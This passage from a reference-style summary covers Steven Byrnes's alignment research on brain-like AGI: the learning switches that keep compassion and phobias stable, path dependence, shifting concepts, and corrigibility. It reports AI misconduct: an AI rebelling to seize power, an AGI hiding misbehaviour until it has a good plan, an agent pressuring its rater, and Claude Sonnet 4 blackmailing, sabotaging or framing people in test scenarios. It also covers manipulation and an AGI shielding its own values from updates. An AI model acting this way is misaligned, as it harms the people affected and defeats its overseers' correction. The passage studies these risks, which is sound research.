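Byrnes proposed a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). When the built-in detectors respond to a person, they turn on a signal that he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). Another part of the brain, the short-term predictor, learns which thoughts tend to accompany the signal. It can then turn the signal on by itself, so the thought of a friend abroad can arouse compassion when nobody else is around.

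The brain also has to avoid unlearning this. Whenever you think about your absent friend, the built-in detectors find nobody there. If the predictor learned from those occasions, it would gradually stop responding to thoughts of people who are absent. Byrnes proposes that its learning rate falls to zero when no person is present, but that it goes on responding to thoughts. A much simplified version of the rule, written for this reference, is

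P ← P + αg(D − P)

Here P is how strongly the predictor responds to a thought, and D is 1 if the built-in detectors find a person and 0 if they don't. α is the learning rate, and g is a switch that is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose P has reached 0.9 for a friend who then moves abroad, and α is 0.1. Thinking about the friend 20 times would reduce P to about 0.11 without the switch, but P would stay at 0.9 with it.

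Taken literally, this rule has a gap, since a predictor that learned only in the presence of people would have no examples of things that aren't people. Byrnes says his account is oversimplified, and the switch works differently in his spider example of the general idea, where the predictor learns while you are paying attention to what you see, but not while you are imagining or remembering something. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, your attention jumps to the spider before the predictor learns anything, so you don't end up afraid of Taylor Swift.

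In this case evolution has set the limit, and it applies only to the predictor. The person's beliefs keep changing, and so do their ordinary desires, which are still updated by a reward that now includes compassion. *Reward Function Design* describes this as generalization "upstream" of the reward, and explains it with another spider example. Suppose you see a big spider and shut your eyes. If the reward function responded only to visible spiders, the bad feeling would stop, and you would soon learn that a spider you can't see is nothing to worry about. But the predictor comes before the reward, so merely believing that a spider is nearby produces a real negative reward, and you keep treating unseen spiders as bad. Byrnes thinks that believing a distant friend is suffering works the same way.

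This is primarily a hypothesis about people and only secondarily a design for AGI. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning rates. He calls his specific circuits for social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He lists several ways the brain might turn learning off and doesn't know which is right. The May 2026 preprint of the work still has "a sketch" in its title.

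### Phobias

A predictor that can trigger a reaction by itself can also preserve a mistake. In someone with a spider phobia, just thinking of a spider causes strong physical arousal. Nothing in the brainstem marks a garden spider as harmless, so the brainstem follows the predictor, and the resulting arousal seems to confirm the prediction. In the formula, D now copies P, so their difference is zero and nothing changes even with learning switched on. The fear can last through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders, and removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. Byrnes equates this with what the blogger Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021.

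An AGI's compassion could go wrong in similar ways. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that its compassion detector might leave people out, so that the AGI cared no more about them than most of us care about bacteria. He also worries that the detector might include too much, so that the AGI spent resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Byrnes's correction

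One commenter on the sculpting post guessed that at least 1–5% of people would just keep pressing Omega's button. The commenter thought that people behave well largely because they depend on one another and because society usually catches and punishes those who don't. States and state-backed companies often escape such punishment, and the commenter gave the colonization of Africa as an example of the result. Byrnes agreed, but said that he uses human kindness as an "existence proof", so his argument doesn't depend on how common it is. That is a fair reply, but the kind people he points to have roughly human powers, and an AGI might have far more. Byrnes went back and forth on this problem in the July 2026 post and concluded that kindness can survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only in a certain kind of setup.

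By then he had also changed his mind about what the Omega scenario shows. He still thought what he had written was correct, but he had been treating limited updating as closely connected with kindness. He now says that a reward function pointed at the right thing, here his belief about whether the aliens are happy, stops him from pressing the button. Limited updating on its own produces phobias and risk aversion.

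The mechanism supports this correction. Byrnes believes that compassion towards friends and spite towards enemies come from the same brain circuit. A switch that stops people from unlearning compassion for absent friends should therefore preserve spite towards absent enemies just as well.

Byrnes uses his own honesty as an example to separate risk aversion from kindness. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that he might stop being honest if he were certain of getting away with it. But he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. And he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, even when he knows it will annoy them, as long as he is confident he's right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and is afraid of failing at that. An AGI that was merely afraid of getting caught would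 wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan.

A commenter on the July post thought risk aversion could be enough, because a sufficiently risk-averse AI would take a small guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing power. In reply, Byrnes imagined people needing an AI's advice to stop someone else's rogue AI. If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of ruling the universe and a 50% chance of catastrophe. If it gives honest advice, people may reject it, which also ends in catastrophe. If they are less than 50% likely to accept it, rebelling offers better odds and a bigger prize, so even a very cautious AI would prefer to rebel. The commenter answered that developers could cheaply train nearly all AIs to be risk-averse, so there might be no rogue AI to stop. But every group able to build a dangerous AI would have to cooperate.

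## When desires stop being updated: accidents of training and shifting concepts

If the updating never stops, people know roughly what the AGI will come to want, because its desires approach the reward function. A researcher can read the function's code and ask which strategies it would score highly. This gives only a partial forecast, because nobody can foresee all the tactics of a much better planner, just as nobody can predict Stockfish's next move in chess. If the updating does stop, the AGI's desires depend on what had happened to it by then and on what it learns afterwards.

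### Accidents of training

Byrnes calls the influence of past accidents path dependence. In the earlier numerical example, an agent frozen after 10 trials prefers honest work forever, while the same agent frozen after 22 prefers pressuring the rater. An AGI that locks in its own desires will lock in whichever ones it happens to have. Besides timing, these may depend on its training environment, on which ideas its learning algorithm picks up easily, and perhaps even on the random numbers it started from.

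Byrnes considers this the lesser danger of under-sculpting. He thinks people could still make some guesses about the outcome. He expects the problem to arise mainly when the AGI itself decides what to lock in, rather than when programmers choose a desire and insert it by hand.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced path dependence in language models. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on artificial documents about a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave. Two models could then end up with different values after identical alignment training because the earlier documents had described different specs.

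One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought that all learning from reward is heavily path-dependent, in people as well as machines, and suggested treating the reward function as the starting point for an "alignment curriculum", in which people teach a young AI much as they raise children. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that a mouse learns to like the smell that comes before cheese but generally unlearns this quickly if the cheese stops coming, whatever happened in its youth. He also cited research showing that identical twins raised in different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as those of identical twins raised together.

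If Byrnes is right, path dependence is mostly a drawback of stopping the updates. But the twin research compares fairly similar upbringings. Byrnes grants that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. AGI training environments could differ even more.

### A fixed desire for a changing concept

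The major peril Byrnes describes is concept extrapolation, meaning how an agent applies a concept to unfamiliar cases, or after its picture of the world has changed. Suppose programmers give "human flourishing" a very high value and permanently fix that value. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, perhaps including health, friendship, laughter and people saying that their lives are going well, and those associations keep changing as the AGI learns.

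A change in the AGI's concept of flourishing could reverse its preferences. Suppose flourishing has a fixed value of 100, and the AGI scores each plan by multiplying that value by how well the plan matches the concept, from 0 to 1. At first, building a hospital matches at 0.6 and keeping everyone blissfully sedated at 0.1, so the scores are 60 and 10. The AGI then studies neuroscience and comes to think of flourishing mainly as a pattern of brain activity it has seen in happy people. The hospital still matches at 0.6, but sedation now matches at 0.9, so the AGI prefers sedation even though the value of flourishing is still 100.

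When Byrnes revised the sculpting post in June 2026, he added an analogy in which the reward function is a radio beacon that a boat steers towards. The beacon is on jagged rocks, so steering towards it for too long wrecks the boat. If the crew stop steering, they don't know where they are (path dependence) or where the currents will take them (concept extrapolation).

Unfamiliar cases can cause trouble even if the world-model doesn't change. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. An AGI that strongly wants to be helpful might predict that this person would be much happier as a non-believer. Talking them out of their religion would be helpful in one sense, since they would suffer less and might be grateful afterwards. But they haven't asked for this, and they would now consider it a terrible thing to do. When the AGI helps somebody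 fix a computer, the same action relieves their frustration and respects their wishes. Its training may therefore never have settled which of the two matters more, and a high value attached to "helpful" as a whole doesn't settle it either.

A human in this position would keep thinking about the case and noticing how they felt about it until they reached a view. Byrnes doesn't know what an AGI would do, because that depends on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing until a competitor overtook it. Or it might replace the confused concept with new ones, which would start out with neutral values and leave it indifferent to the person. He expects new technology and cultural change to produce much stranger cases.

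### Why the concepts seem stable to us

Byrnes thinks "human flourishing" only seems resistant to this problem to many people because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". Many words have approval or disapproval built in, as in the old joke "I am firm, you are obstinate." If someone describes a strange future and asks whether the people in it are flourishing, you imagine it from several angles, see how you feel, and probably say yes if it seems good.

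So whenever you apply the concept, you consult your own innate reactions and the moral reasoning you have built on them. It seems to handle new cases well because you decide whether a case fits partly by whether you approve of it. The same goes for "helpfulness" and "following norms". An AGI could learn these words from watching people without having the reactions, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that would look surprisingly blatant to us. Programmers could try to give it human-like social instincts, but that would be his other plan, which is based on a better reward function.

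The argument is a good reason to distrust our sense that the concept is stable. It doesn't show that an AGI would apply the concept badly, because an AGI that could accurately predict people's reactions might apply it well without having those reactions itself.

Researchers also disagree about how bad the mistakes would be. Byrnes sees some consensus that an AGI maximizing a flawed reward would be catastrophic. When an AGI's concepts shift, some people still expect human extinction, while others expect the AGI to go wrong gradually, or a good future that falls well short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures, partly because he thinks most common-sense ideas about what is good rest on hopelessly confused concepts. He admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it."

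### Looking for concepts that would not shift

One response is to find something more precise for the AGI to want. Byrnes associates this hope with Jeremy Gillen and some of the researchers who study "natural abstractions", concepts that any capable mind would supposedly arrive at. He says the programme is "not obviously doomed", but he sets three requirements. The concept must be precise in today's world and in every future world the AGI could bring about. A powerful AGI must also be able to pursue it single-mindedly without doing harm. Diamond, for example, is a fairly precise concept, but an AGI that wanted only diamonds would have no use for people. Finally, pursuing the concept must help society withstand other, out-of-control AGIs.

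Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three requirements. He thinks that work on natural abstractions tends to overlook the first. To judge whether a new technology is good, the AGI has to judge the world that would exist after people adopted it, and that world's natural concepts may differ from ours.

He looked at several candidates in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026). Corrigibility means, roughly, accepting correction from people, which includes not talking them out of it. An AGI that wants to be corrigible would need to tell manipulation from good advice. Byrnes argues that people draw this line using an unscientific idea of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, it feels as though Bob's will caused the press and yours didn't. This intuition treats a person's will as having no prior cause.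 But the better an AGI can predict people, the more clearly it will see that their deepest desires also have causes, some of which it could influence. Byrnes fears that the distinction would then stop restraining it.

Attempts to define manipulation more rigorously have run into other problems. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, suggested as a stopgap that designers penalize an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Designers could instead build an AI that gives people information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this appealing but doubts such an AI could explain anything difficult. A good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and new beliefs often bring new desires.

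John Wentworth argued in the comments that a precise concept of non-manipulation probably exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the parts working on these overwrote one another's goals, the whole system would fail, so any general intelligence must have some form of non-manipulation to prevent this. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't have such separate parts. It focuses on one piece of a plan at a time and keeps the overall goal in the background. Wentworth answered that people often do lose track of the overall goal. He also called his own argument "frustratingly non-constructive", since it doesn't show what the concept is. Even if Wentworth is right, a rule that stops an AGI's parts from interfering with one another wouldn't necessarily stop the AGI from manipulating people.

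### Do today's models already extrapolate well?

Current chatbots give sensible answers about bizarre hypothetical societies. Byrnes anticipated this objection in a footnote to the sculpting post, where he doesn't count such cases as truly unfamiliar because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He had in mind something more like an ancient Egyptian's first sight of the modern world.

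One commenter pointed out that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter also thought that people learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare came later and owed a lot to explicit reasoning, but some people have come to feel it viscerally. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human, but doubted that people handle truly new moral situations well either; ancient Egyptians, for example, would fault us for not worshipping Ra.

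A second commenter guessed that Claude 4 Opus's moral judgments about possible futures are closer to Byrnes's own than most people's would be after a day's reflection. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) similarly wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what a median human would want, though he thought it was a close call. He was still very worried about future systems.

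Byrnes told the first commenter that today's language models are basically fine because they imitate people, but he doesn't expect this to last, partly because he thinks competition will favour AIs that bend rules. He thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. Movements for universal compassion also draw on an innate drive. Nobody has founded a movement to ensure that trees have an even number of leaves, because no innate drive makes people want that.

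He also conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion of stable concepts in the wrong way. The concession seems warranted, because these models lack human innate drives and still apply moral concepts well in many new cases. But we can't tell from this whether their judgments would survive a long period of further learning, or whether a different kind of AI would *want* to act on similar judgments.

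### What alignment training has shown

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far trained values carry over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples it fell to about 1%.

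They got the same result with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million by using conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

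Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging overall picture in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious method generalized poorly.

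Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that values carry over to new situations better when a model learns the reasons behind them. But they didn't test models whose understanding of the world had changed radically. The improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward if its training encouraged this. The methods also build on what a model has already learned from human writing, and it is unclear what would play that role in an AGI that got its desires from a reward function. This is therefore weak evidence about brain-like AGI, though it does count against assuming that trained values never extend beyond the cases used in training.

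### The dilemma restated

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes restated the problem as two related dilemmas. One, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma," is a short version of the dilemma in the sculpting post. It concerns an AGI that learns its gut reactions from a system that labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. New technology will eventually create situations where the labels don't match what the designers intended, but an AGI that stops learning from the labels faces the problem of shifting concepts.

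The "value drift dilemma" concerns particular values, such as the conviction that torture is bad. If designers don't lock in this conviction, they can't predict whether the AGI will still hold it after radical changes in technology and understanding, but locking it in rules out moral growth and makes the AGI brittle. For example, people who locked in their values a few centuries ago would probably have locked in their acceptance of slavery.

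Byrnes found all of these options unacceptable. He kept rejecting a plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other side. He began to feel that this proved there was no good solution, but decided that this conclusion was "dumb", because human societies would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible.

A commenter on the sculpting post correctly objected that "under" and "over" suggest a happy medium, when an AGI can have both problems at once. In the boat comparison, a crew that stops steering halfway to the beacon is closer to the rocks and also adrift. Similarly, an AGI could learn to exploit one flaw in its reward before the updates stopped, and then have its other desires shift as its concepts changed. The commenter still thought the names useful, because reducing one problem may make the other worse, and the best available option may lie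 somewhere in between, though it might not be good enough.

### Why Byrnes leans towards continued updating

Byrnes tentatively concluded that, if designers have to choose, they should mostly keep updating the AGI's reactions rather than lock in its values. One reason is that people's reactions also keep being updated. This is only partly reassuring, because human values change slowly and no single person has the power he expects an AGI to have.

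Another reason involves his favourite use for the first brain-like AGI, a plan he says he hates and expects to fail, though less than the alternatives. The AGI would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that reads everything available, works out how the world could protect itself from out-of-control superintelligence, and explains the options to people. It could think about some of the most confusing changes before they happened, because it would start work before anybody had deployed radical new technologies. Byrnes admits that this only delays part of the problem, since an AGI could overturn its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy. He quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing one's faith in God is a fairly mild change of this kind. A former believer still sees a world of people and objects, and so has much less to rethink than someone who starts to see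 only microscopic particles.

His last reason is that the AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. This brings back part of the problem he was trying to avoid, because an AGI that had learned to value only *seeming* honest would protect that value instead. Even if the AGI did value honesty, its idea of honesty could shift while it was protecting that value.

An AGI that guarded its values would still have some advantages over one whose values its programmers had frozen. It could block a few harmful updates and accept the rest, and it could reconsider what honesty requires when its picture of the world changed. But this helps only if the designers have already given the AGI good values and it understands them well enough to recognize a harmful update. Byrnes is therefore relying on the AGI to make a choice he hasn't been able to make himself.

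Byrnes planned to work next on how differences in innate drives lead to differences in adult personality, so that designers could aim for traits such as a sincere interest in the truth. Judging by their titles, the posts he published between then and the end of August 2026 were on other subjects, including how language models learn and the dangers of building AGI from reinforcement learning and search.
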